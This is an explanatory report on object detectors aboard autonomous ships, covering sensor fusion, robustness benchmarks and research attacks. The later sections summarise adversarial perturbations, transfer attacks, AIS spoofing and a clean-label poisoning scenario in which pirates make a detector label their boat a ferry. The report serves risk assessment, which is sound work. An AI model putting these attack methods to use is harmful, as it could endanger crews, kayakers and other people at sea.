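# AI object detection on autonomous ships: failure risks, adversarial attacks and the lack of recorded incidents

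## How autonomous ships detect objects, and what an attack on detection is

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) can operate, to some degree, without human action on board. It needs a substitute for the officer who keeps watch from the bridge. Part of that substitute is usually an object detector, a trained model that draws boxes around the objects in a camera image and gives each box a class, such as "ship" or "buoy", and a confidence score. Software then combines the boxes with radar data and with AIS (Automatic Identification System), the radio messages in which ships report their identity, position, course and speed. The combined picture is used either to inform a crew or to steer the ship automatically.

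Detectors make mistakes in fog, glare and darkness. Researchers have also shown that a person can cause mistakes on purpose, for instance with a printed pattern. Yet there appears to be no public record of a deliberate attack on a working ship's detector. How reassuring this is depends on how many autonomous ships are sailing, how detection works aboard them, and what counts as an attack.

### Degrees of autonomy

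The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has kept one definition since 2018. A MASS, in the words of IMO (2018), is a ship which "to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction". IMO also drew up a scale of degrees, for a review of how its existing treaties would apply to such ships. Crossley (2026), in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, explained the scale to members of the ship insurer West P&I:

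1. Seafarers aboard run the ship with automated processes and decision support. Some operations may run unsupervised at times.
2. People elsewhere control the ship remotely, with seafarers aboard.
3. People elsewhere control the ship remotely, with no seafarers aboard.
4. The ship's own systems make decisions and carry them out.

Shipowners had begun to see questions about "degree of autonomy" on forms. Read alone, the definition of the first degree fits much of the world's ordinary fleet, and Crossley advised answering "not applicable" for a conventional ship.

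The scale has since lost its official role. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) contains the new MASS Code, a voluntary set of rules for cargo ships from July 1, 2026. The Code's definitions do not include the four degrees. They instead use "modes of operation", which describe whether a function runs autonomously or by remote control and whether anyone is on board. A ship may change mode during a voyage. The older terms are still in use, and the shipping news site gCaptain reported that the Code covers four degrees of autonomy.

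Modes are more useful for understanding detection because the Code treats situational awareness and collision avoidance as separate functions. Software may keep the lookout while an officer steers, or it may do both.

### Ships in service in 2026

Few large ships sail without a crew. *New international framework will regulate ships* (IMO, 2026) describes the number of crewless or remotely operated ships as limited, with more in trials. *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) credits the container ship Zhi Fei with the first fully autonomous end-to-end container voyage. That voyage doesn't show how many hours the ship has since spent under its own control.

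Japan offers firmer evidence of routine use. Three ships passed inspection there as autonomous vessels between December 2025 and March 2026 and entered commercial service, according to The Nippon Foundation (2026), which finances the project. One of them, the 135-meter container ship Genbu, has sailed between Kobe and Tokyo since January 30, according to the foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026). The project calls these ships "Level 4-equivalent", which the foundation defines as a fully automated voyage without human intervention in designated waters. This scale differs from IMO's, and the label describes what the system can do, so a ship with this label may still have crew on the bridge. The ferry Olympia Dream Seto detected a ship ahead and rerouted itself in a demonstration, but its operator plans to use the autonomous functions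 fully only once the crew knows the system better, according to JST, Japan's science and technology agency.

A Korean project aims to leave a ship's bridge empty for part of the voyage. In June 2026, Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, the navigation firm Avikus and ABS, a classification society (a body that sets and checks technical standards for ships), agreed to study the idea for a 325,000-ton ore carrier. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a concept study that will end in a technical publication. Officers would leave the bridge only in defined low-risk conditions, such as open-ocean passage. Small craft are mostly a problem near the coast, so the plan would keep people on watch roughly where detection is hardest.

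Most navigation AI on large ships still assists a crew. The Maritime Executive, in *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*, put most recent ventures in that group, and Avikus's navigation support system is standard on new HD Hyundai ships. When an advisory system raises a false alarm, an officer has to look out of the window to check. When it misses an object, the officer is no worse off than without the system, unless the officer has come to rely on the screen. Where software steers the ship, the same errors affect the steering unless a supervisor catches them in time.

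Small uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) are further along. Reiner (2026) reports in *Autonomy Offshore* that they already survey seabeds, inspect cables and monitor wind farms. Reiner cites a count of 825 commercial designs and prototypes, but the figure includes underwater vehicles and counts models on offer rather than vessels at sea.

### A kayak, from sensor to rudder

A ship traveling at 12 knots almost straight toward a kayak 500 meters away will reach it in 81 seconds.

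The kayak sends no AIS messages. The international requirement to carry AIS covers ships of at least 300 gross tonnage on international voyages, other cargo ships of at least 500, and passenger ships of any size. Radar may not help much either, because a low plastic or wooden hull returns only a weak echo of its radio waves. *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025) lists wooden boats and floating debris among the things radar may fail to detect. Sea waves also return echoes ("sea clutter"), and a filter strong enough to remove them may also remove the kayak's.

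That leaves the camera. If the image is 3,840 pixels wide and spans 60 degrees, a four-meter kayak seen side-on at 500 meters is about 29 pixels long and, with its paddler, about 7 pixels high. The detector has to find this patch among thousands of similar-looking wave crests, draw a box around it and label it.

Next comes sensor fusion, the step that combines the sensors into one picture. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *NavEYE*, describe a shipboard system that does this in stages. The software first pairs AIS reports with radar echoes. For each possible pair it takes the differences in latitude, longitude, speed and course, and divides each by its expected error:

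$$D = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\Delta_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the difference in one quantity and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation for that quantity. A 60-meter difference adds little to $D$ if errors of 120 meters are normal, but a lot if errors of 20 meters are normal. The software rules out pairs whose $D$ exceeds a set limit, then chooses the one-to-one matching with the smallest total $D$. It merges each pair into one position, giving radar less weight at long range because radar error grows with distance. Finally, it attaches the camera's boxes to these positions by comparing bearing and distance.

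The kayak has no AIS report and perhaps no radar echo to match with its detection box, and a single camera gives only a rough distance. Somebody has to decide in advance what the software does with unmatched boxes. Keeping them all will make the ship maneuver for wave crests, but if the software drops them, it will ignore the kayak.

If the box survives, tracking software links it with boxes from earlier and later frames and estimates the object's motion. Trackers commonly wait for several detections before they confirm a contact and delete it after a run of misses, so a single bad frame seldom matters, though ten seconds of them may. The software then uses the track to calculate how close the ship and the object will pass, and when. If the kayak lies still 20 meters to one side of the ship's path, the ship will pass 20 meters from it in 81 seconds. A planner, which can only avoid contacts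 that have been detected and tracked, then looks for a change of course or speed that gives more room and follows the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea.

Every sensor in this chain has its own blind spots. The table draws mainly on the comparison in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026).

| Sensor | What it adds | What it misses or gets wrong |
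|---|---|---|
| Visible-light camera | Detail, type of object | Loses objects in haze, rain, snow, darkness and glare; gives no direct range |
| Thermal camera | Warm objects at night | Hot backgrounds, heavy rain; coarser image |
| AIS | Identity, position and course at long range | Anything without a working transmitter; false reports pass as true ones |
| S-band radar | Long range in bad weather | Small targets; sea clutter |
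| X-band radar | Finer resolution, small boats and buoys | Sea clutter, rain and snow |
| Lidar (laser ranging) | Shape and distance to within centimeters | Anything far off; haze, rain and reflections from water |

According to the survey's text, X-band radar fails in poor visibility, but the survey's comparison table lists rain and snow as sources of interference and does not list haze. The table also leaves out hearing. According to The Maritime Executive, most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet evaluate sound signals or VHF radio calls, so a paddler's whistle would probably have no effect.

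A container ship appears on AIS, radar and camera, so if one source fails, the other two can still show it. A kayak may appear only on camera. Sensor fusion therefore gives the least protection to the people who would be hurt worst in a collision, and an attack on the camera's detector matters most for them.

### Thresholds and scores

A detector produces many more boxes than needed, most with low confidence scores. The designer sets a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. A score can be read as a probability only if someone has checked it against how often the boxes are correct.

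If a test set contains 100 real objects, a detector with a confidence threshold of 0.25 might find 90 of them and also report 30 that do not exist. At a threshold of 0.6, it might find 70 and make only 5 false reports. Raising the threshold therefore reduces needless maneuvers and false alarms that a crew might learn to ignore, but the detector misses more real objects, such as kayaks. No threshold removes both kinds of error, so people have to choose a threshold by weighing the safety risks of each kind.

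Researchers usually summarize a detector's accuracy in one number, mAP50, which is 1 for a perfect detector. They count a box as correct if it has the right class and the area it shares with the true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together. They then vary the detector's confidence threshold and record, at each setting, precision (the fraction of reported boxes that are correct) and recall (the fraction of real objects the detector found). The area under the curve of precision against recall is the average precision for one class, and mAP50 is the mean over all classes.

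The number is good for comparing detectors on the same images, but it has limits as evidence about a particular ship. It covers all thresholds, while the ship runs at one. It averages over classes, so 0.95 for cargo ships, 0.95 for ferries and 0.50 for kayaks gives 0.80, which hides the low score for kayaks. It also counts some detections of small objects as misses because of position errors that matter little for navigation. Moving the kayak's 29-by-7-pixel box three pixels vertically reduces the overlap to 0.4, which counts as a miss, although the bearing is still right. Finally, it scores images separately, whereas a collision depends on what happens over a minute or two of approach.

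### Why a detector misses what is there

Weather and light are the most familiar cause. Liu and colleagues give the standard model of haze, in which the brightness that reaches the camera is

$$g = f\,t + A(1 - t)$$

where $f$ is the brightness in clear air, $A$ the brightness of the haze and $t$ the share of light that gets through. Suppose the kayak has brightness 0.6, the water 0.4 and the haze 0.8. If a fifth of the light gets through, the camera records 0.76 for the kayak and 0.72 for the water. The difference between them has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.04. The detector may be working exactly as its designers intended and still have very little to go on. Corruption robustness is the term for how well a detector keeps its accuracy when images degrade in this way with no attacker involved.

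Faults in design and training can also cause a miss, even on a clear day. The training images may contain hardly any kayaks, the threshold may be too high, or the fusion software may throw away unmatched boxes. These faults will cause a miss again whenever the same situation comes up.

Deliberate deception differs from accidental failure because an attacker chooses the time and place. Tony Boylen of the classification society Lloyd's Register, whom Allan quotes in *MASS*, makes a similar distinction when he lists software errors, sensor limitations and algorithmic errors alongside cyber threats as new kinds of risk. An attacker can also take advantage of the other causes of failure, by waiting for fog or looking for a weakness left by poor training. Whatever the cause, the ship's log may contain the same record afterward, with no detection box where there was a kayak.

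### Attacks on the model and attacks on its signals

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model so that the model makes an error. The attacker may want the detector to miss an object, report one that does not exist, or misclassify one. Misclassification can matter a lot at sea because a power-driven vessel must normally keep out of the way of a sailing vessel. An adversarial patch is a printed or digital pattern designed to cause such an error. A printed patch only has to be in the camera's view, so the attacker does not need access to the ship's computers.

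A poisoning attack happens earlier, when someone tampers with the training data so that the finished model makes mistakes. Poisoning can leave a backdoor, a hidden flaw that appears only when a trigger chosen by the attacker is in view. A model with a backdoor can do well on every ordinary benchmark because its images do not contain the trigger.

Spoofing means sending false signals to a ship's sensors, such as AIS messages from ships that do not exist or fake signals from GPS and other satellite positioning systems (GNSS). AIS does not authenticate messages, so a receiver has no built-in way to tell an invented ship from a real one.

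The difficulty of attacking a model depends heavily on the attacker's access to it. In an open-box attack (many papers write "white-box"), the attacker has the model itself and can calculate how each change to the image will move the confidence score. In a closed-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and read the results. An attacker who cannot do even that has to develop the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one. A stranger in a passing boat would normally be in this last position, unless the supplier built its model from a published detector, in which case the attacker can download the same starting point. A successful open-box attack in a laboratory shows that a weakness exists, but it is much less informative about who could exploit that weakness at sea.

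The most important distinction for the evidence is between deceiving the model and falsifying its inputs. A patch deceives the model, because the camera records the scene correctly but the detector misreads the image. An invented AIS contact is a false input. The receiver decodes the message correctly and no trained model need make an error, but the content is false. False satellite positions have a less direct effect. A ship needs its own position to place radar echoes on the chart. If that position is off by 200 meters, every echo is too, while the AIS reports of nearby ships stay where they were, so the two may no longer match. Some attacks do both. For example, a person who breaks into the ship's network and alters the video before it reaches the detector falsifies an input to deceive the model.

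IMO has adopted rules for the VHF data exchange system, a successor to AIS that adds authentication to make spoofing harder. It expects the rules to take effect on January 1, 2028. Authentication doesn't protect against a patch, because a patch has no sender to verify. A false AIS message reaches every receiver in range, so other ships or a shore station may notice that something is wrong. The only record of a patch may be the camera footage of the ship that passed it, which someone would have to keep and review.

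## Tests of maritime detectors in bad weather and poor light

A detection missing from a ship's log can result from fog or from a deliberate attack, so recognizing an attack requires knowing how often detectors fail without one. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which score detectors against objects that people have marked in images.

### Simulated bad weather

*Enhancing the dependability of autonomous surface vehicles through robustness benchmarking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy detectors lose as images get worse, starting from three public datasets. SeaShips has 7,000 images of six types of ship, all from cameras on shore. The Singapore Maritime Dataset (SMD) is video, also mostly from shore. SSAVE has only 827 images, taken from a barge and a drone on Belgian inland waterways, but they include channel markers and many small objects.

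The team then used a computer to degrade the test images in 25 ways, called corruptions. Fifteen come from ImageNet-C, a standard test for image classifiers, and include noise, blur, snow, fog, low contrast and file compression. Four are new and designed for vessels: rain, drops on the lens, sun glare and partly hidden objects. Five more combine two corruptions that often occur together, such as rain and fog, and the last applies a random pair to each image. Every corruption has five levels of severity. For drops on the lens, the program calculates how light would bend through drops on a pane of glass, with 60 drops at the lowest level and 300 at the highest.

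Wang and colleagues tested 13 models fast enough for live video, from four families: YOLOv8, SSD, NanoDet-Plus and RT-DETR. The first three are convolutional networks, which combine information from small patches of an image. RT-DETR is a transformer, a newer design that can directly relate distant parts of an image. All the models had been trained only on the original images.

The main measure is the share of its normal accuracy that a model retains under a corruption $c$:

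$$R_c = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} \text{mAP50}_{s,c}}{\text{mAP50}_{\text{clean}}} \times 100\%$$

The numerator is the average mAP50 over the five severities $s$, and the denominator is the mAP50 on the original images. Take YOLOv8n, the smallest YOLOv8 model, under the contrast corruption, which pulls light and dark areas toward the same gray. It scored 0.993 on the original SeaShips images. The published table gives only the average over the five severities, so these five scores are invented to match it: 0.95, 0.85, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.13. Their mean is 0.566, and dividing by 0.993 gives 57.0%, which is the published loss of 43.0%. A detector with this average could therefore work well in slightly flat light and hardly at all in very flat light.

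Drops on the lens reduced the same model's accuracy by only 1.7%, and low contrast alone reduced it by 43.0%. When Wang and colleagues combined the two, the loss was 59.5%. If the two effects had multiplied, the model would have kept 56% of its accuracy, but it kept 40.5%. Testing one condition at a time can therefore make a detector look safer than it is, because bad weather usually brings several at once.

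The table shows the percentage of mAP50 that five of the models retained on SeaShips-C, the degraded version of SeaShips.

| Corruption | YOLOv8n (smallest) | YOLOv8x (largest) | SSD-R50 | NanoDet-Plus-m | RT-DETR-R50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Drops on lens | 98.3 | 99.3 | 93.5 | 93.6 | 99.3 |
| Sun glare | 95.5 | 96.7 | 91.6 | 92.0 | 95.7 |
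| Fog | 95.0 | 98.2 | 89.0 | 72.5 | 99.4 |
| Rain | 78.2 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 88.7 | 75.5 |
| Snow | 59.3 | 74.9 | 61.3 | 52.4 | 58.4 |
| Low contrast | 57.0 | 69.6 | 74.4 | 49.2 | 93.8 |
| Frost and fog | 41.7 | 60.4 | 41.4 | 24.3 | 56.3 |
| Low contrast and drops | 40.5 | 52.4 | 47.6 | 25.9 | 67.9 |
| Average of all 25 | 79.1 | 85.4 | 76.2 | 72.4 | 84.6 |

Pixelation, file compression, changes in brightness and slight warping of the image did almost no harm. Larger models generally held up better. YOLOv8n and YOLOv8x had identical scores on the original images, so a buyer who looked only at those scores would have no reason to choose the larger model, which processes about a third as many images per second. RT-DETR-R50 was hardly affected by low contrast but did worse than YOLOv8x in rain and snow, so the better choice depends on the weather along the route.

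Retained accuracy is a relative measure, so a poor detector can score well on it. YOLOv8n retained 74.6% of its accuracy on the degraded SSAVE images and 71.3% on the degraded SMD images. But its score on the original images was only 0.799 for SSAVE, compared with 0.985 for SMD, so its average score on degraded images was about 0.60 for SSAVE and 0.70 for SMD.

It is uncertain how well these results carry over to real weather, because the simulations are crude in places. The rain is thin streaks drawn over a clear image, much like the standard model in Liu and colleagues' survey, which treats rain as a layer added to the picture. Real rain also roughens the water and wets the lens. The simulated glare is a bright disk with spikes on the upper edge of the object, without the glittering path that a low sun makes on the water. Wang and colleagues defend simulation by citing earlier research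 in which gains on artificial corruptions carried over to real images. They call for studies to check how far this holds for vessels, and say they simulated bad weather because labeled images of it are scarce.

### Real fog, glare and rain

For *WUTDet*, Liang, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected 100,576 images from a working supply vessel, most of them over three months, in the waters around Zhoushan in China. They sorted their test images into fog, glare, low light, rain and normal conditions and ran 20 detectors on them. Their score averages over ten overlap requirements, from 50% to 95%, so it is stricter than mAP50 and falls when boxes are slightly misplaced.

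Rain lowered every detector's score. The best detector, a transformer called DEIM-D-FINE-S, dropped from 71.9% in normal conditions to 65.5%, and a small YOLOv8 model dropped from 61.7% to 56.7%. Glare lowered the best detector's score by about one point, while the YOLOv8 model scored slightly higher than in normal conditions.

The paper's discussion describes a loss of accuracy in fog, but its table shows that every detector scored higher in fog than in normal conditions. The best detector's score rose by a point and the small YOLOv8's by more than five. All of them also scored higher in low light.

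Detectors more likely score higher in fog because annotators could mark only the ships they could see than because fog helps detection. A ship hidden by fog goes unmarked, so missing it doesn't lower a detector's score, and the ships that are marked tend to be near and large. The counts fit this explanation, as foggy images average 2.9 marked ships and normal images 4.0. Liang and colleagues also discarded images with severe blur, which may have removed some of the worst conditions.

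Labels on real fog images can be wrong. Simulated fog avoids this problem because the labels come from the clear image, so a ship hidden by the fog still counts as a miss, but the simulated weather is partly inaccurate. A better test would use real fog and take the labels from radar or AIS, although these would still leave out kayaks.

Some causes of failure have no separate category in either test. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) lists wakes and rapid changes in appearance, along with glare, among the failure modes that recent maritime datasets have exposed. A wake is a bright, moving, high-contrast shape with no solid object in it, and it can hide a small boat.

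### Small objects and darkness

Distance is a problem even in good weather. In the WUTDet tests, DEIM-D-FINE-S scored 88.4% on large ships and 56.7% on small ones, those covering less than 32 by 32 pixels. The small version of YOLOv8 scored 87.2% and 33.5%. A kayak 500 meters away measures 29 by 7 pixels, well below the 32-by-32 limit.

Liang and colleagues counted only 15 small objects among the 9,221 in SeaShips, or 0.16%. A detector could miss all 15 and its overall score would hardly change. The losses in the table above are therefore for large, mostly nearby ships, and they provide very little evidence of how well a detector would find kayaks in the same weather.

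Detectors also often shrink images before analyzing them, to save time. Shrinking a picture from 3,840 pixels wide to 640 leaves the kayak about 5 pixels long and 1 pixel high. In one WUTDet comparison, increasing the image width from 640 to 1,333 pixels raised a detector's score on small ships from 3.7% to 34.5%, but cut its speed from 7.9 to 3.0 images per second.

MaCVi, a workshop series on maritime computer vision, ran a competition to detect objects in thermal images from German, British and Dutch waters. Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues (2026), in *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)*, report that 63.4% of the marked objects were small. The median buoy or other navigational object measured about 8 by 19 pixels. The winning entry combined six models and reached an mAP50 of 0.83, against 0.63 for the organizers' simple baseline, but it needed two to three minutes per image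 on a data-center processor. A ship at 12 knots would reach a kayak 500 meters ahead in 81 seconds, before the entry had processed one image. The winning team had also trained on the test images, using its own models' predictions as labels, so the score doesn't measure performance on unseen images.

Another MaCVi contest required models to process at least 30 images per second on a small onboard computer. The entries labeled pixels as water, sky or obstacle instead of drawing boxes. The winner found about 70% of the floating and moving obstacles, and about 37% of its reported obstacles were false. These results are closer than the thermal contest's to what a small USV could achieve today, because the models had to run on hardware that such a vessel can carry. In *WA-YOLO* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a detector for small objects in glare and low light ran at 118 images per second on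 a workstation but only 17 on an embedded device.

Night is harder still, even with extra sensors. In a third contest, teams had an ordinary camera, a thermal camera and lidar. The organizers scored each system from 0 to 100 on how well its outlines of moving obstacles overlapped the true ones. The winner scored 78.8 by day and 35.4 at night, and the runner-up fell from 70.3 to 7.4. Some of the drop may be because teams had labels for the daytime images and could tune their systems on them, while the night images were hidden. Thermal cameras and lidar don't depend on daylight, but they made up for only part of what the ordinary camera lost in the winner's system and hardly any of it in the runner-up's.

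### New waters and unfamiliar objects

Ships travel beyond the waters where their detectors' training images were collected. To approximate this, Liang and colleagues built a mixed test set, Ship-GEN, from their own images and two other datasets, WSODD and WaterScenes. The detector DEIM-D-FINE-S, trained on WUTDet, scored 71.8% on WUTDet's own test images but 46.3% on Ship-GEN. The same detector scored 31.9% on Ship-GEN when trained on WSODD and 25.4% when trained on WaterScenes.

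These losses are large, and they may understate the difficulty. The mixed set includes images from all three datasets, so each detector was tested partly on images similar to those it was trained on, and its score might be lower on entirely new waters. But part of the drop may reflect differences in how people drew the boxes for each dataset, because the strict score penalizes a box that is slightly looser than the test set's. A cleaner experiment would hold back every image from one port and have the same people label the images from all ports.

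More data from more places would help, but *Domain Adaptation from Generated Multi-Weather Images for Unsupervised Maritime Object Classification* (Song, Huo and colleagues, 2025) found that real maritime images have a "long tail" in both object types and weather. A few common kinds make up most of the collection, while many rare kinds have only a handful of examples each, and a rare object in rare weather may have none. *Neptune-X* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) addressed the same shortage by generating artificial maritime scenes for training, which improved accuracy most in poorly represented settings.

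The usual scores do not measure how well a detector finds objects outside a dataset's categories. SeaShips labels six types of ship. A kayak in one of its images would be unlabeled, so missing it would not lower a detector's score, and reporting it as a vessel would count as a false detection. *MVTD* (2025), a dataset of about 150,000 video frames for testing trackers, has four categories: boat, ship, sailboat and USV. A tracker can do well on all four without ever having followed a swimmer, a drifting container or a log.

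Merging categories can also hide a detector's failure to find rare objects. WUTDet has only one class, "ship", which is reasonable because a ship must avoid vessels of every type. Wang and colleagues merged SMD's ten classes into one because several had very few examples. Suppose a test set has 990 cargo ships and 10 kayaks, and a detector finds every ship and no kayak. Its average recall across the two classes is 50%, but its recall rises to 99% if they are merged.

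The closest test on unusual objects is another MaCVi contest, which uses a dataset called LaRS. Its images show the view from a USV, and its eight types of obstacle include swimmers, animals, paddle boards and a class called "other". The score, panoptic quality, measures how well a system both finds objects and traces their outlines. The best system, a specialized model that the organizers ran outside the competition, scored 95.4 out of 100 on water, sky and fixed obstacles such as shore, but averaged 43.0 on the eight obstacle types. The contest doesn't fully test unfamiliar objects, because the training images include the same eight classes and a system can learn from them what "other" usually looks like.

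Driftwood is dangerous to fast vessels. According to a project description published by FFG, Austria's research funding agency, current detectors often miss driftwood and buoys because these objects lie mostly under water and waves sometimes cover them. A person who watches the same patch of sea for a while can notice an object that keeps reappearing, but most detectors analyze each frame separately. Tracking software can link detections across frames, but only if the detector has found the object in those frames.

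### From frames to voyages

Benchmark size is measured in images, which makes some benchmarks look larger than they are. *SeaClips*, a video dataset for maritime detection, has 31,000 frames, but they come from 74 clips averaging 14 seconds each, or about 17 minutes of video in total. If a detector misses a boat in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next, because frames a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical.

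Statisticians correct for this by estimating how many independent observations a clustered sample is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of frames, $m$ is the number per clip and $\rho$ is how similar the results within a clip are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 31,000 frames, 419 per clip and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.5, the dataset provides about as much information as 148 independent frames. If a detector missed 10% of objects, the margin of error would be nearly 5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 if all the frames were treated as independent.

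Similar frames cause a second problem if they are split between the training and test sets, because the detector is then tested on near-copies of images it was trained on. Liang and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping one frame every one to five seconds and removing images that looked too alike. They describe balancing the two sets by ship size and type of scene, but don't mention keeping all frames from one video in the same set.

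Repeated use of a test set can also inflate scores. Kiefer, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026), in *5th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)*, report that all three top teams in a contest on working out a boat's path from its video chose some settings based on their test leaderboard scores. The organizers warn that the results may overstate performance on new data. The workshop had no contest for detecting obstacles on the surface.

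A collision rate can't be calculated from a detector's miss rate alone, however accurately the miss rate is measured. Suppose a detector misses a kayak in 30% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is $0.3^{10}$, about six in a million, and the tracker will pick up the kayak almost immediately. If the detector instead always finds seven kayaks out of ten and never finds the other three, perhaps because their hulls are the color of the water, the miss rate per frame is still 30%, but those three remain undetected for the whole approach. A benchmark that scores single images can't distinguish these cases. For estimating collision risk, it is more useful to measure the distance at which the ship's software first confirms a track, and the share of approaches in which that distance leaves enough room to turn. Other sensors or a watchful officer may also prevent a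 collision, and a benchmark of camera images doesn't account for either.

There is a similar gap in testing for false alarms. Liang and colleagues removed frames without ships, which is reasonable for a dataset about finding ships, but most frames at sea may be empty. A camera running at ten frames per second produces 864,000 frames a day. If nearly all are empty and the detector reports a nonexistent object in one of every 10,000, it makes about 86 false detections a day. The tracker will discard isolated ones, but those from a persistent patch of foam or glitter on the water may get through and cause the ship to change course.

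Wang and colleagues say that their benchmark's list of corruptions is not exhaustive and rests partly on their own judgment. They started from 19 single corruptions, which can form 171 pairs and 969 groups of three. The benchmark tests five pairs systematically and samples others at random, always with both corruptions at the same severity. It has no groups of three, so it does not cover a cold, wet evening with spray on the lens and the sun on the horizon. It also omits anything the team did not think of, such as a film of dried salt or a reflection of the ship's own lights in a bridge window.

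A good benchmark score is evidence of how well a detector works in the conditions the benchmark lists. It can support a claim about other conditions only if there is reason to think they resemble the listed ones. That reason has to come from outside the benchmark, whether from time at sea, accident reports or deliberate attempts to make the detector fail.

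## Attack experiments on recorded images and ship tracks

Researchers have carried out most of their attacks on maritime detectors on computers, using stored images. They alter an image, or the data used to train a model, and count the resulting errors. These experiments are cheap and safe, but what they reveal about danger at sea depends largely on what the attacker is allowed to change.

### Faint changes to the whole image

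The oldest evasion attacks change every pixel of an image slightly, in a pattern that pushes a model toward a wrong answer. A limit, $\epsilon$, keeps the change small:

$$|x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every pixel } i$$

Here $x_i$ is the original brightness of a pixel, from 0 to 1, and $x'_i$ is its brightness after the attack. A limit of 0.1 allows each pixel to change by up to a tenth of the range from black to white.

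Lee and Lee (2023), in *Evaluating the Vulnerability of YOLOv5 to Adversarial Attacks*, applied this idea to ships. They trained a small detector, YOLOv5s, on SMD-Plus, a corrected version of the Singapore Maritime Dataset. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was 0.896. They calculated the patterns on six general image classifiers, so the attacker needs no access to the detector. They used each classifier with four methods at five strengths, which produced 120 altered copies of the test images. The table shows the detector's accuracy under the most and least harmful of the 24 combinations of classifier and method at each strength.

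| Limit on the change, $\epsilon$ | Accuracy, most harmful combination | Accuracy, least harmful combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.809 | 0.873 |
| 0.05 | 0.568 | 0.837 |
| 0.1 | 0.355 | 0.768 |
| 0.2 | 0.037 | 0.731 |
| 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.711 |

Lee and Lee judged that people would struggle to tell changes of up to 0.1 from ordinary camera noise. At that strength, the detector lost between 14% and 60% of its accuracy. The simplest of the four methods caused the largest losses and also leaves the most visible noise. Accuracy at 0.1 was at least 0.608 under the other three.

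Lee and Lee did not test images with random noise of the same strength as their attack. Random noise also lowers a detector's accuracy, which is why Wang and colleagues included it among their corruptions. Comparing the two results would show how much harm the calculated pattern does. Some of the loss at 0.1 and above may come from the detector's sensitivity to noise in general.

Lee and Lee's results are evidence about evasion, because the accuracies in their tables come from testing one model, trained on SMD-Plus, on the 120 altered sets. They nevertheless describe their attack as tampering with training data, which would make it poisoning.

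### Attacks that carry over between models

Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, measured how well attacks prepared on a substitute YOLO detector work against a victim YOLO detector. They trained six versions of YOLO on seven combinations of three public datasets: SeaShips, SMD-Plus and ABOships-PLUS, which contains images taken from a sightseeing boat. They then used each of the 42 resulting models to prepare attacks on all 42, including itself. Of these 1,764 attacks, 42 were open-box because the substitute and the victim were the same model.

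Manasut and colleagues tried to make the attacked detector report ships that did not exist. They changed no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels, or about 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1, less than a third of the strength at which Lee and Lee saw their larger losses. They measured success by the relative drop in the detector's mAP50.

The best substitutes, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, caused an average loss of about 11%. Losses were smaller in the 432 attacks where the substitute and the target had no training images in common. In these attacks, substitutes trained on a single dataset caused average losses of 2.2% for ABOships-PLUS, 6.4% for SeaShips and 7.4% for SMD-Plus, and the attacker's choice of YOLO version made no significant difference.

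Substitutes trained on ABOships-PLUS caused an average loss of 13.5% across all victims, but only 2.2% across victims that shared no training data with them. Knowing the victim's training data seems to help an attacker greatly, but part of the difference may reflect easier test images. Manasut and colleagues tested each victim on images from its own datasets, and victims tested on ABOships-PLUS, which has many small vessels, lost the most. Victims that shared no data with the substitutes were not tested on those difficult images.

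An attack can also add many false ships while barely lowering mAP50. Suppose a detector finds all 100 real ships in a test set with scores above 0.8, and an attack adds 500 false ones with scores near 0.5. Average precision stays at 1 because every real ship scores higher than every false one. But on a vessel with a threshold of 0.25, all 500 would appear as obstacles. The number of false boxes at the vessel's own threshold would be a better measure of this kind of attack.

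In both studies, the attacker can change the digital image before it reaches the detector, but has access to the victim model only in the 42 open-box attacks. At sea, changing the image would mean breaking into the camera or the ship's network. An intruder who did this could also cut or replace the video without any knowledge of machine learning, but an officer or remote operator watching the same video would probably not notice a faint pattern.

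Manasut and colleagues write that an attacker who prepares patterns during a voyage needs a lot of computing power and very little delay, while stickers or patches have to work in changing light and at different angles and distances. They also write that an effective attacker needs detailed knowledge of the target system, although their experiment assumes only that the victim uses a popular model and public data.

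### Poisoned training data

In a clean-label poisoning attack, the attacker adds normal-looking, correctly labeled images to the training data. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues introduced the method for image classifiers in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018). The attack changes how the model classifies one chosen image without degrading its overall performance.

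Lee and Lee (2023), in *Vulnerability of Clean-Label Poisoning Attack for Object Detection*, applied the method to ships in a hypothetical scenario meant to raise awareness. Pirates publish a tampered dataset, and a developer of collision-avoidance software trains a detector on it. When the pirates' boat later approaches a ship in a setting like the one they prepared for, the detector classifies the boat as a ferry.

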